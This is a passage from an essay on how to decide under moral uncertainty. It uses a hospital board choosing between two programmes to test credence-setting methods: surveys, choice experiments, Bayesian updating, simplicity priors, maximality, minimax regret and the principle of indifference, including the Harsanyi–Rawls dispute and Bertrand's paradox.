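The board could look for people who have thought about the theories for longer. *Survey Results*, from the online philosophy index PhilPapers, reports how 1,741 philosophers answered a question about normative ethics in 2020. Respondents could endorse several answers.

| View | Endorsed, alone or with others | Endorsed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.05% | 19.70% |
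| Consequentialism | 30.56% | 21.42% |
| Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 25.04% |

The first column counts some philosophers more than once and omits views outside the three families, so it isn't a probability distribution, even though it sums to almost 100%. Only about two thirds of respondents endorsed exactly one of the three families, and the rest gave combined or different answers. Takeshita and colleagues cited the same percentages, rounded, to support equal credences.

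The families are also too broad for the hospital's decision. The welfare and priority theories are both consequentialist, because both judge a programme by its benefits. If the board ignores virtue ethics and uses the second column, the promise theory gets 48% and the other two theories share 52%. A then wins only if the welfare theory gets more than about 54% of that share, and the board can't tell from the survey question how to divide it. The board also can't infer a philosopher's scores from the family of theories she favours. About 31% of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, but only 22% would push a man off a bridge to save five people, so at least a quarter of the consequentialists must have given some other answer.

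Even if the theories were perfectly specified, a 25% share of adherents wouldn't give a theory a 25% probability. How strongly the survey supports a theory depends on how reliable and how independent the philosophers are. Suppose that everyone who endorsed a single theory chose independently, and that each was 10% more likely to choose the correct theory than either of the others. Virtue ethics had 63 more exclusive supporters than consequentialism, so the survey would multiply the odds of virtue ethics over consequentialism by 1.1^63, or about 400. If philosophers instead learned their views from their teachers in groups of about ten, the 63 extra supporters would amount to about six independent opinions, and the factor would be about 1.8. If philosophers were no more likely to choose a correct theory than an incorrect one, the factor would be 1.

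PhilPapers describes the survey as an exercise in the sociology of philosophy rather than philosophy itself. Without a view about how often philosophers are right, the board can learn from it only what philosophers believe. The survey can at least help the board decide which theories to include.

### Asking the public

A public hospital might prefer to consult the people it serves. A questionnaire can ask them how certain they are of moral claims, but an answer of "60% certain" may not be a credence in the philosophers' sense. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, found that ordinary people separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values, but that their concept of uncertainty about values rests on different metaethical assumptions from the philosophers' concept. They also did not regard moral ignorance as an excuse.

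Choice experiments avoid asking about certainty. Respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in known ways, such as how many patients benefit and whether someone breaks a promise. The analyst then assumes a formula like

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + e^(−s × lead))

where "lead" is A's lead on the respondent's own weighting and s measures how consistently she chooses the better option. A computer program sorts respondents into classes with similar weightings and estimates each class's share of the population. The analyst can treat each class as a moral theory and its share as a credence. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, take an empirical approach to moral uncertainty in AI, and Szabo and Modgil list their work among attempts to combine the values of different groups in a society.

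The shares measure support, as they do in surveys of philosophers. We also can't tell credences from goal weights by looking at choices, as the example of welfare and beauty showed. Nor can we use choices to compare stakes across classes, because doubling a class's scores and halving its s leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. If a class has large estimated scores, its members may care a great deal or may just answer consistently.

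### Credences that vary with the action

Because surveys usually describe generic situations, Szabo and Modgil adjust the resulting credences to the circumstances, separately for each action. For each theory and action, a factor between 0 and 1 represents how well the theory can evaluate that action under the circumstances. The agent multiplies each theory's initial credence by its factor, then rescales the results so that the credences for that action sum to one.

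In Szabo and Modgil's example, the firefighting robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. It can't predict the consequences of saving the insulin, so utilitarianism's credence is multiplied by 0.1 for that action. This gives 0.06 for utilitarianism and leaves deontology at 0.4, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.13 and 0.87. The consequences of rescuing the patient are clear, so the credences for that action stay at 0.6 and 0.4. They also offer a more cautious version, in which the agent takes the smaller of the factor and the credence instead of multiplying them. For the insulin, this gives rescaled credences of 0.2 and 0.8.

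The proposal conflicts with the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil show this with a weaker robot and two kinds of utilitarianism. Under act utilitarianism, the robot calculates the consequences of each action. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows a rule where there is one and calculates only where there isn't. There is a rule for rescuing the patient, which the robot can apply reliably, but none for the insulin.

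| | Credence for insulin | Score of insulin | Credence for patient | Score of patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The insulin scores one point higher under both theories, yet the robot rescues the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that combining averaging with either kind of adjustment violates the principle.

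They regard the result as a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a defect. At the University of California, Berkeley, departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but the university overall admitted men at a higher rate because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. Similarly, the robot's average for the patient comes mostly from the theory that gives high scores to both actions.

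The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. Berkeley's totals describe real applicants, and men and women did apply to its departments in different proportions. But if one of the robot's two theories is correct, it is correct for every action. If the robot's scores are right, saving the insulin is better whichever theory is correct. If the scores are unreliable because the robot calculates badly, it should correct them for likely errors and then average them using the same credences for every action. That procedure can't violate the principle, because an action that scores lower than another on every theory also has a lower average.

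Action-specific credences also make the verdict depend on where a theory's scale starts. Subtracting one point from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores leaves the theory unchanged if only differences in score are meaningful. But the averages become 1.8 for the insulin and 1.74 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin.

### Deferring to experts

People often adopt an expert's probability when they can't assess the evidence themselves. The board could do this with an ethicist, or mix her credences with its own. Suppose the board has equal credences and the ethicist has 0.2 in the welfare theory and 0.4 in each of the others. A leads by 1/3 on the board's credences and trails by 0.8 on hers. If w is the weight given to the ethicist, A's lead on the mixture is

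(1 − w)/3 − 0.8w

and B wins when w is above about 0.29. So the board needs to know how much better her judgement is than its own, and it has little to go on. A weather forecaster's record shows how often it rained when she gave a 70% chance. An ethicist has no such record, because nobody can check her past judgements about theories against the truth.

One objection to deference is that a person who keeps a promise only because an expert told her to may do the right thing without understanding why it is right, and many philosophers think this falls short of what morality requires of her. The objection has some force for individuals, but a hospital's patients mainly need the board to make the right decision. A more serious difficulty is that experts disagree, so the choice of ethicist may determine the verdict. The board could choose an ethicist whose training and arguments impress it, but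 its own moral views will probably affect which arguments it finds convincing.

Experts agree more about some particular questions than about theories. In the PhilPapers survey, 63% would divert a trolley from five people towards one and 13% would not, and 82% considered a first-trimester abortion in ordinary circumstances permissible while 13% did not. A board that trusts ethicists might therefore do better to ask them directly about its two programmes instead of setting credences in theories.

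### Learning from intuitions

Philosophers commonly test moral theories against judgements about cases. Bayes' rule makes this a calculation. For a theory T and a piece of evidence E,

P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / Σ P(Ti) × P(E given Ti)

The board multiplies its prior credence in each theory by the probability of the evidence if that theory is correct, then rescales.

Suppose the members consider a hospital that could break a promise to a dying patient in order to help other patients slightly more. They all find that breaking it seems wrong. They estimate that this reaction had a probability of 0.9 if the promise theory is correct and 0.45 if either of the others is. Starting from equal credences:

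| Theory | Prior | Probability of the reaction | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1/3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1/4 |
| Promise | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1/2 |
| Priority | 1/3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1/4 |

A's lead becomes 1.5 − 1 − 0.75, or −0.25, so one intuition has moved the hospital's money to B.

The result now depends on the third column. The promise theory is a claim about what is right, so it implies no probability for people's reaction to a story unless the board adds an assumption about how well intuitions track moral truth. Parents may teach children to keep promises because it is useful, whichever theory is correct. In that case people would react in much the same way under all three theories, and the reaction would be weak evidence for any of them. If the reaction's probability under the welfare and priority theories is above 0.6, instead of 0.45, A stays ahead.

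The board must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it gave the promise theory a third of its credence partly because breaking promises seems wrong, it has already used that intuition. And reactions to ten stories about broken promises aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, since a single habit of mind could explain them all.

### Preferring simpler theories

Bayes' rule needs a prior. One suggestion for setting it comes from the theory of prediction, where a hypothesis often gets a lower prior the longer its shortest statement is. To apply this to ethics, the board would write out each theory, count its principles, and halve the prior for each additional one. Suppose the welfare theory needs one principle and the other two theories need two each, because one adds a duty to keep promises and the other adds a rule about priority. The priors are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and A wins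 by 1.75 points.

The count depends on what the board treats as a single principle. It could count "keep your word" as one principle, the welfare theory as two and the priority theory as three. The welfare theory would count as two because it must define welfare and explain how to add it up. The priors would then be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 respectively, and A's lead would shrink to 1/7. If each additional principle cut the prior to a third rather than a half, B would win by 3/13. Such choices eventually matter little in a science with plenty of data, but the board has little data to correct them.

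It is also unclear why the correct moral theory should be simple. Scientists can point to simple hypotheses that went on to predict new observations, but ethics has no comparable record. A prior that favours short lists of principles counts against particularism, roughly the view that morality doesn't consist of general principles. In the PhilPapers survey, 34% of respondents leaned towards particularism and 55% towards generalism.

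Setting priors by simplicity also doesn't protect the board from swamping. A version of the welfare theory with stakes of 10^100 takes only a few more symbols to write than one with stakes of 6, so its prior is lower, but by far too little to offset its higher stakes.

### Whether evidence makes priors converge

The choice of prior would matter less if evidence eventually made people's credences converge. Bayes' rule gives some reason to expect this. For any two theories, the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each theory. People who agree on those probabilities multiply by the same number, however different their priors are, so enough evidence favoring one theory will make it the more probable of the two for everyone who gave it a nonzero prior.

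Suppose one member has credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the welfare, promise and priority theories, and another has 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The first supports A and the second supports B. They then encounter several independent intuitions, each twice as probable under the promise theory as under the others. After n of them, the sign of A's lead for the first member is the sign of

6 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 × 2^n − 3 × 0.1

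which turns negative at the fifth intuition. The members now agree on B, although the first has a credence of 0.78 in the promise theory and the second has 0.96. Verdicts can thus converge well before credences do.

Now suppose the first member suspects that upbringing explains most intuitions, and thinks each intuition is only 1.1 times as probable under the promise theory. She would need 33 of them to change her mind. If she thinks upbringing explains them entirely, no number would be enough. Disagreement about how to interpret the evidence can therefore prevent convergence even when everyone follows Bayes' rule. Such disagreement is common in ethics because which intuitions people trust often depends on the theory they already favour. For example, a utilitarian is more likely than a deontologist to dismiss the intuition about promises as a product of upbringing.

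Evidence also can't distinguish between theories that agree on every case people have clear intuitions about. These theories may still disagree about the unfamiliar cases where a board most needs help, such as programmes that affect very large populations.

Philosophers have access to the same arguments and thought experiments, yet among those who endorsed a single family of moral theories in 2020, the three families had similar numbers of supporters. Philosophers agreed much more on some practical questions. For example, 75% considered the death penalty impermissible and 18% considered it permissible. That agreement may come from shared evidence, but it may also come from similar education and politics.

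### Keeping a set of credences

If the members still disagree after considering the evidence, the board can keep every list of credences it finds defensible instead of choosing one. MacAskill and colleagues write credences as exact numbers for convenience, but think their arguments would work just as well with imprecise ones. If the board keeps several lists, it needs a rule for choosing a programme when they lead to different recommendations.

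Maximality rules out an option only if some other option has higher expected choiceworthiness on every list in the set. If the set contains every possible list of credences, maximality permits both programmes, because A is better when the welfare theory is certain and B is better when the priority theory is. A smaller set can rule one out. If the board agrees only that the welfare theory has more than a third of the credence, for example, only A is permissible. When the set is bounded by straight lines, the board needs to check only its corners, because A's lead over B in expected choiceworthiness elsewhere in the set is a weighted average of its leads at the corners. Suppose the promise theory is at least as probable as the welfare theory, which is at least as probable as the priority theory. A's leads at the corners are then −2, 2 and 1/3, so both programmes are permissible.

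Starting with every possible list of credences is modest, but it prevents the board from learning from evidence. The board would update each list by Bayes' rule, but however many intuitions supported the promise theory, some list would have started with a high enough credence in the welfare theory to still favour A. The board has to exclude some lists before the evidence can narrow the set. If it keeps only lists that give every theory a starting credence of at least 0.1, five intuitions like those in the convergence example leave B as the only permissible programme.

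Applying maximality to one decision at a time can also lead to choices that are worse on every theory. Suppose the hospital has B and can swap it for A, which changes the scores on the three theories by +6, −2 and −3. It can also accept a separate contract, which changes them by −5, +3 and +4. If the set includes all possible credences, the board may refuse each offer, because some credences make it worse than doing nothing. But accepting both would score one point more on every theory than refusing both. The board can avoid this loss by evaluating whole plans instead of single choices, provided it knows which offers are coming.

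When maximality permits several options, the board may want a rule that picks one. MacAskill and colleagues mention that one might defend maximin for people who have no clue what probabilities to assign, but its verdict depends on arbitrary zero points. Minimax regret avoids that problem because it uses only differences in score. An option's regret on a list of credences is how far its expected choiceworthiness falls short of the best option's. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across all the lists in the set is smallest.

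With all credences allowed, A's worst regret is 3, when the priority theory has all the credence, and B's is 6, when the welfare theory has it all. Minimax regret therefore picks A. The rule needs no distribution over the set of credence lists, but its result now depends on the most extreme lists. If the board excludes every list that gives the welfare theory more than half the credence, B's worst regret falls to 2 while A's stays at 3, and the rule picks B. The result also depends on the exchange rate between theories. With all credences allowed, halving the welfare theory's scores makes the two programmes tie at 3.

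Adding an option can also change the choice, even if the board rejects that option. Suppose a third programme, C, scores 12 on the priority theory and zero on the other two. With all credences allowed again, A's worst regret rises to 9, because C is far better than A if the priority theory is correct. B's worst regret is still 6 and C's is 8, so the board now picks B over A, although neither programme has changed.

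## Equal credences and the principle of indifference

A board that keeps every defensible list of credences may find both programmes permissible, and a tie-breaking rule such as minimax regret then makes the choice depend on the most extreme lists. The board can avoid this by settling on one list. The usual choice is the centre of the triangle, which gives each theory a credence of one third. On that list, A leads by a third of a point. The hospital example has used this list from the start without any argument for it.

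The standard argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* credits the name to John Maynard Keynes, who criticized the principle. The idea goes back at least to Laplace, who defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, meaning cases that we are equally uncertain about.

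### Arguments for equal credences

Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant knows nothing else. If someone secretly swapped the labels on two doors, her evidence would be the same, so her probabilities should be too. Her probabilities stay the same under every such swap only if she assigns a third to each door. The hospital's board could argue similarly that if the case for each theory is equally strong, nothing but the names would be left to justify unequal credences.

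Unlike the contestant, who has no evidence about where the prize is, the board has centuries of moral argument, so it has to claim that the evidence is balanced. The obvious way to define "balanced" is that each theory is equally probable given the evidence, but the principle was supposed to establish that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this threat of circularity as one of the main objections to the principle. The contestant can see that the doors are symmetric before considering probabilities, but the board has to weigh the moral arguments first, and doing so already gives it credences in the theories.

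The board might also be unable to favour any theory, yet not judge the evidence for them to be balanced. If the evidence for the welfare and promise theories were exactly balanced, one more minor argument for the welfare theory should make it more probable than the other. Most people who are torn between the theories wouldn't be moved so easily, which suggests that they find the evidence hard to compare. A set of credences describes their position better than a credence of one third in each theory. Roger White has defended principles of indifference, but *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that his defence fails.

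Defenders of the principle reply that any unequal list would express knowledge the board doesn't have. In a more cautious version of this argument, the error in a list of credences is the sum of the squared distances from the truth. Equal credences have an error of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 2/3, whichever theory is correct. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error could be as high as 0.98, and every unequal list has a worst case above 2/3. Equal credences therefore minimize the board's worst possible error. They don't make the board likely to be right, and a board with reason to think the worst case improbable has less need to minimize it.

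The physicist Edwin Jaynes generalised the principle to cases where someone knows a little. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ pi × log pi

Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with what one knows. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.10 for equal credences over three theories, 1.03 for credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and zero for certainty in one theory. If the board knows nothing relevant, it therefore gives each theory a credence of one third. If it knows only that the promise theory is twice as probable as the priority theory, it assigns about 0.346 to the welfare theory, 0.436 to the promise theory and 0.218 to the priority theory, and A leads by 0.55.

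Maximizing entropy can also discard information. Suppose the board ranks the priority theory first, the welfare theory second and the promise theory last, and allows ties. Equal credences satisfy that ranking, so maximizing entropy still selects them, and A wins by 1/3. With centroid weights for the same ranking, B wins by 7/18.

No probability distribution can give equal probability to every item on an infinite list. For example, a promise might bind the hospital for one generation, two, three, and so on without limit. If the board fixed the average at four generations, the maximum-entropy probabilities would be 1/4, 3/16, 9/64 and so on, each three quarters of the one before. But the board would need some basis for choosing that average, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no general theory prescribes which constraint to add.

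### Harsanyi, Rawls and an equal chance of being anyone

In political philosophy, equal probabilities lead directly to a moral conclusion. John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they would still know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences. The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed a similar thought experiment in which everyone assumes an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility. In a society of n people with utilities u1 to un, that expected utility is

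(u1 + u2 + … + un)/n

which is the society's average utility. As *Original position arguments* explains, Harsanyi's parties therefore choose a form of utilitarianism.

Rawls denied that the parties have any basis for estimating such probabilities. They should choose by the worst position they might occupy, and he argued that this leads them to equal basic rights and to the difference principle, which favours the society whose worst-off members do best. Take two societies of ten people:

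| | Nine people | One person | Average over people | Average over the two positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society X | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Society Y | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.5 |

Harsanyi's parties choose X because its average over people is higher. Rawls's choose Y because its worst position is better.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, leads to absurd decisions. It does when people know the probabilities, since almost everything worth doing carries a small risk of disaster. But as *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* points out, Rawls recommends maximin only when there is no basis for assigning probabilities. Harsanyi and Rawls therefore disagree about whether ignorance is itself a basis for assigning them.

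Equal chances lead to average utility only with a further assumption about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak also lets the parties reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, but she gives more weight to the worse outcomes, which favours the worse off. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* argues that her version of the equal-chance assumption is untenable.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, holds that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a mistake in decision theory. They model different moral ideals, which are autonomy and reciprocity for Rawls and impersonal concern for Harsanyi. On this reading, assigning equal chances expresses a commitment to count each person once. It doesn't describe anyone's evidence, since nobody really has a one-in-ten chance of being each member of society X.

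The best defence of Harsanyi's equal chances relies on people's claim to equal consideration, so it doesn't extend to moral theories, which have no such claim. If the welfare theory is false, the board wrongs nobody by giving it a credence below one third.

Harsanyi's argument also depends on counting people. If the parties instead gave equal probability to the two positions, well off and badly off, they would choose Y, as the last column shows. There is a good moral reason to count people instead of positions. A board that gives equal credence to moral theories has to decide what counts as one theory, and it has no comparable reason for its choice.

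### What counts as one theory

Suppose a member of the board points out that the promise theory comes in two versions. On one version promises bind because other people rely on them, and on the other they bind because the person who made them gave her word. Both versions give programme A a score of 4 and programme B a score of 6. With equal credence in each of the four theories, A's lead is

(6 − 2 − 2 − 3)/4 = −1/4

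so the hospital should now run B. Nobody has learned anything about the patients or found a new argument for keeping promises. A's acceptability index, when every list of credences is equally likely, falls from 1/2 to

6/8 × 6/8 × 6/9 = 3/8

because the two versions together now average half the credence, where the undivided theory averaged a third.

A member who prefers A can do the same with the welfare theory, by separating a version about pleasure from one about satisfied desires. If both versions score the programmes as before, A wins by 1¾ points at equal credences and its index rises to 19/24. These changes come from the credences, not the averaging formula. If the board divided the promise theory's third between its two versions, a sixth each, every total would stay the same. But each version would then have less credence than the other theories, and the board can't reach that result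 just by treating all the theories on its list alike.

Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made the general point that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on which of these she applies it to.

My Favourite Theory has a similar problem even when the agent's credences don't come from indifference. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, an agent can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 60% in hedonistic utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, so the rule requires her to kill. Then she learns that hedonistic utilitarianism has two slightly different forms, and she gives each a credence of 30%. The non-consequentialist theory now has the highest credence, so the rule forbids her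 to kill, although both forms of utilitarianism still require it.

Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation in which they give different prescriptions. This test removes the arbitrariness, but it separates theories that differ only slightly. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, spread equally over 98 versions that differ slightly in how much extra weight they give the worse off. The versions give different prescriptions in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories. Under My Favourite Theory, she should then follow utilitarianism even where all 98 versions of prioritarianism imply that doing so is wrong.

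Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers that this objection depends on one of two assumptions. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. That rule, My Favourite Option, can lead an agent through a cycle of choices that leaves her worse off. The second is that the 98 versions belong together. If they do, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, which defenders of My Favourite Theory can use too. He adds that an arbitrary element in a theory, such as the exact weight it gives to the worse off, may justify scattering credence across the theory's versions.

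The reply is clever, but its second half only helps if someone can say what the grouping is. Gustafsson himself now rejects My Favourite Theory for a different reason. Suppose an agent has half her credence in each of two theories and is about to read an article that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory the article supports, she will then choose between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory always selects the first. Whichever theory is correct, there is a 60% chance that the article supports it, so always taking the first option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, on each theory, while always taking the second is worth 4 on each. He shows that the problem also affects My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and equal variance.

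My Favourite Option avoids the individuation problem as long as the credences are fixed, because splitting a theory doesn't change the total credence behind each option. It doesn't avoid the problem for a board that sets its credences by indifference. With three theories, B has a 2/3 probability of being right. If the board lists three versions of the welfare theory and gives all five theories equal credence, A has a 3/5 probability of being right.

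### Even over what?

Some moral disagreements are about a quantity, so there is no list of options to count as there was with the board's theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe a government that must decide whether to tax carbon emissions and doesn't know how to weigh future people against present ones. The government could express the weighting as a discount rate r, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year people must wait for it.

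Suppose the tax costs 100 points now and brings one point every year for ever, starting next year. The benefits are worth

1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + 1/(1 + r)³ + … = 1/r

so the tax is worthwhile if r is below 1%. The government is sure that the right rate lies between 0.1% and 10% and has no opinion beyond that. It can spread its credence evenly over the rate, over the logarithm of the rate, or over 1/r, the number of points the benefits are worth.

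| Even spread over | Probability that r is below 1% | Average value of the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| r | 9% | 47 |
| log r | 50% | 215 |
| 1/r | 91% | 505 |

The tax fails in the first row and passes easily in the other two. The limits also matter. If the lowest possible rate were 0.01%, the average would rise only to 69 in the first row but to about 1,450 in the second.

This is a moral version of a paradox that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. An even spread over side length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot. Such a cube has a face area below 1/4 of a square foot, so an even spread over area gives a probability of 1/4. Its volume is below 1/8 of a cubic foot, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8. Shackel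 argues in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are exactly two strategies for escaping the contradiction, which he calls the Distinction strategy and the Well-posing strategy. The first is to distinguish several problems that share the same wording, and the second is to find a reason why only one answer is right.

An animal's moral weight raises the same difficulty. Suppose relieving a chicken's suffering matters at least a thousandth as much as relieving a person's, and at most equally. Spreading credence evenly over the weight gives an average of about 0.5, so two chickens count for as much as one person. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the weight gives an average of 0.14, so it takes about seven chickens to equal one person. The board could also spread it evenly over the number of chickens that equal one person, from 1 to 1,000. The average weight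 is then 0.007, so it takes about 145 chickens. With the same distribution, averaging the number of chickens instead of the weight gives about 500, because that calculation holds a chicken's value fixed and lets a person's value vary.

"Uniform weights" is ambiguous in the same way. A's index was 1/2 when every list of credences was equally likely, but 7/12 when the weights came from three uniform draws divided by their sum. To see where 7/12 comes from, call the draws U1, U2 and U3. A wins when

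U1 > U2/3 + U3/2

The right-hand side is never above 5/6, so the probability that U1 exceeds it is one minus its average, or 1 − (1/6 + 1/4) = 7/12. The first procedure suits an analyst who imagines people dividing a fixed total among the theories, and the second suits one who imagines them rating each theory separately. Both analysts can correctly say they used uniform weights. A's average lead is a third of a point under both procedures, so the choice between them matters only to someone who uses the index or a rule other than averaging.

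Random scores can cause problems, just as random weights can. An analyst may know how many years of life each option gives people but not how much a theory values each extra year. Dias and Vetschera examine a simple method for such cases in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*. The method lists the levels the options reach and gives the lowest a utility of zero. It then draws a random number for each of the other levels, sorts the draws, assigns them in order and divides by the highest. The resulting curves are biased towards a particular shape, even though no level gets special treatment.

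Dias and Vetschera's examples include two attributes, each with twelve levels between 0 and 100. Most levels are low on the first attribute (2, 4, 6, 9 and so on) and high on the second (98, 96, 94, 91 and so on). The method makes a level's average utility depend only on its rank. A level of 50 is ninth of the eleven levels above zero on the first attribute, so its utility averages 9/11, or 0.82. On the other attribute, 50 is the second level above zero, so its utility averages 2/11, or 0.18. When they plot curves for both attributes from the same random numbers, the two sets bend in opposite directions.

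A moral theory gives extra weight to the worse off if its value curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. With this method, an analyst who claimed to know nothing about how much priority the worse off deserve would give them a lot if most options produced low welfare, and would do the reverse if most produced high welfare.

Adding evenly spaced levels removes the bias but makes all the curves nearly straight. The utility of the middle level has a standard deviation of about 0.11 with 19 levels between the ends, and about 0.07 with 49. Dias and Vetschera propose first drawing the midpoint's utility uniformly at random between the utilities of the two ends, then repeating this for the middle of each half, and so on. The midpoint's utility then has a standard deviation of 0.29, and they find that methods of this kind perform much better. Their method still requires a choice of scale, because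 the midpoint between 1 and 100 years is about 50 years on a linear scale but 10 years on a logarithmic one.

### Invariance and Jeffreys priors

Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring people to assign the same probabilities in any two problems where they have the same knowledge. To do this, they list the changes that leave the problem essentially the same and look for a distribution that none of these changes alters. In some problems, only one such distribution exists.

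For the discount rate, such a change might be measuring time in different units. If the government's ignorance is the same whether it thinks in years or decades, its distribution shouldn't change when every rate is multiplied by a constant. Only an even spread over the logarithm of the rate meets this condition. But over all positive rates, that spread has an infinite total, so it isn't a probability distribution. The government has to add limits, and with fixed limits the distribution does change with the unit. The government's ignorance also isn't the same in every unit, because it knows how long people live and how far ahead they plan.

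The requirement works less well for moral weights. Someone who claimed complete ignorance about how chickens compare with people should have the same distribution over their relative weight after swapping the two. If a chicken could have 1/1,000 of a person's weight, it could also have 1,000 times a person's weight. A uniform distribution over the logarithm of the weight between those limits is unchanged by the swap, but it makes a chicken count for 72 people on average. Almost everybody will say they know enough to reject that. But then the original and swapped descriptions don't involve the same knowledge, so the symmetry no longer applies.

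The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives the same probabilities on any scale, whether the unknown quantity is written as r, log r or 1/r. The analyst specifies how probable each possible observation is for each value of r. The prior's density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply those probabilities change as r changes. Changing the scale changes the density by just the amount needed to keep the prior probabilities the same.

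This solves Bertrand's paradox for anyone who can complete the first step. In ethics, the observations would presumably be intuitions. Suppose people's intuitions about a chicken's moral weight scatter around the true value. If the scatter is equally wide whatever the true weight, the Jeffreys prior is uniform over the weight, and two chickens equal one person. If the scatter is proportional to the weight, the prior is uniform over its logarithm, and it takes seven chickens to equal one person. So the board would need a theory of how moral intuitions err before it could choose a prior to represent its ignorance of a chicken's moral weight. Even in statistics, the prior depends on the planned experiment. For example, the prior over a coin's bias is different if the plan is to toss the coin a fixed number of times than if the plan is to toss it until a fixed number of heads has come up.

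The triangle also has a Jeffreys prior, the Dirichlet distribution with alpha equal to 1/2, under which A's index is about 0.46. But this prior represents ignorance about how often each of three outcomes occurs in repeated trials. The board's three theories aren't outcomes of a trial, since the same one is always correct.

### A privileged list of theories

If one way of dividing up the possibilities were the right one, the board could apply indifference to that division. The finest division seems the least arbitrary, and Gustafsson and Torpman's test leads to roughly that division. Suppose there are three cases in which someone might lie, and a moral view either permits or forbids the lie in each, which makes eight possible views. If the board gives all eight the same probability and then becomes certain that the first lie is permissible, the probability that the third is permissible stays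 at one half, so the board can never learn anything about one case from another.

Rudolf Carnap faced this problem in his work on inductive logic. His preferred measure gives equal probability to each possible number of individuals with a property, then divides that probability equally among the ways of getting that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the case of three individuals and one property. If the individuals are the three lies and the property is being permissible, "all permitted" and "none permitted" get 1/4 each, and each of the six mixed views gets 1/12. After the board learns that the first lie is permissible, the probability that the third is permissible rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This is more sensible, but Carnap got it by building in a preference for uniformity, and particularists, who doubt that morality follows general principles, would object to that preference.

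Physicists have had to make the same kind of choice. With two particles and two states, they can count which particle is in which state, which gives four cases and a probability of 1/4 that both are in the first state. They can count only how many particles are in each state, which gives three cases and a probability of 1/3. If they also rule out two particles sharing a state, one case remains and the probability is zero. Photons follow the second way of counting and electrons the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no known particle follows the first. Experiments showed which count was right for each kind of particle, but no experiment would show a board that it had counted moral theories the wrong way.

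### Grouping theories into families

A more modest repair is to group similar theories into families, give each family equal credence and divide it equally among the members. Someone who discovers a second version of the promise theory then changes only how that family's share is divided, and A's lead stays the same. The acceptability index can be protected too. The general Dirichlet distribution allows a separate parameter for each theory. If the two versions of the promise theory get 1/2 each and the other two theories get 1, the index is

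(3/4)^½ × (3/4)^½ × 2/3 = 1/2

as it was before the split.

The board still has to choose the families, and the hospital's three theories can be grouped in several reasonable ways:

| Families | Credences (welfare, promise, priority) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory by itself | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +1/3 |
| Welfare and priority together, because only benefits count | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Promise and priority together, because something besides total benefit counts | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | +1¾ |
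| Welfare and promise together, because neither favours the worst off | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | −1/2 |

The second row divides moral theories into consequentialism and its rivals, as textbooks do. That division is convenient for organising an ethics course, but this convenience is little reason to assign half the probability to each side.

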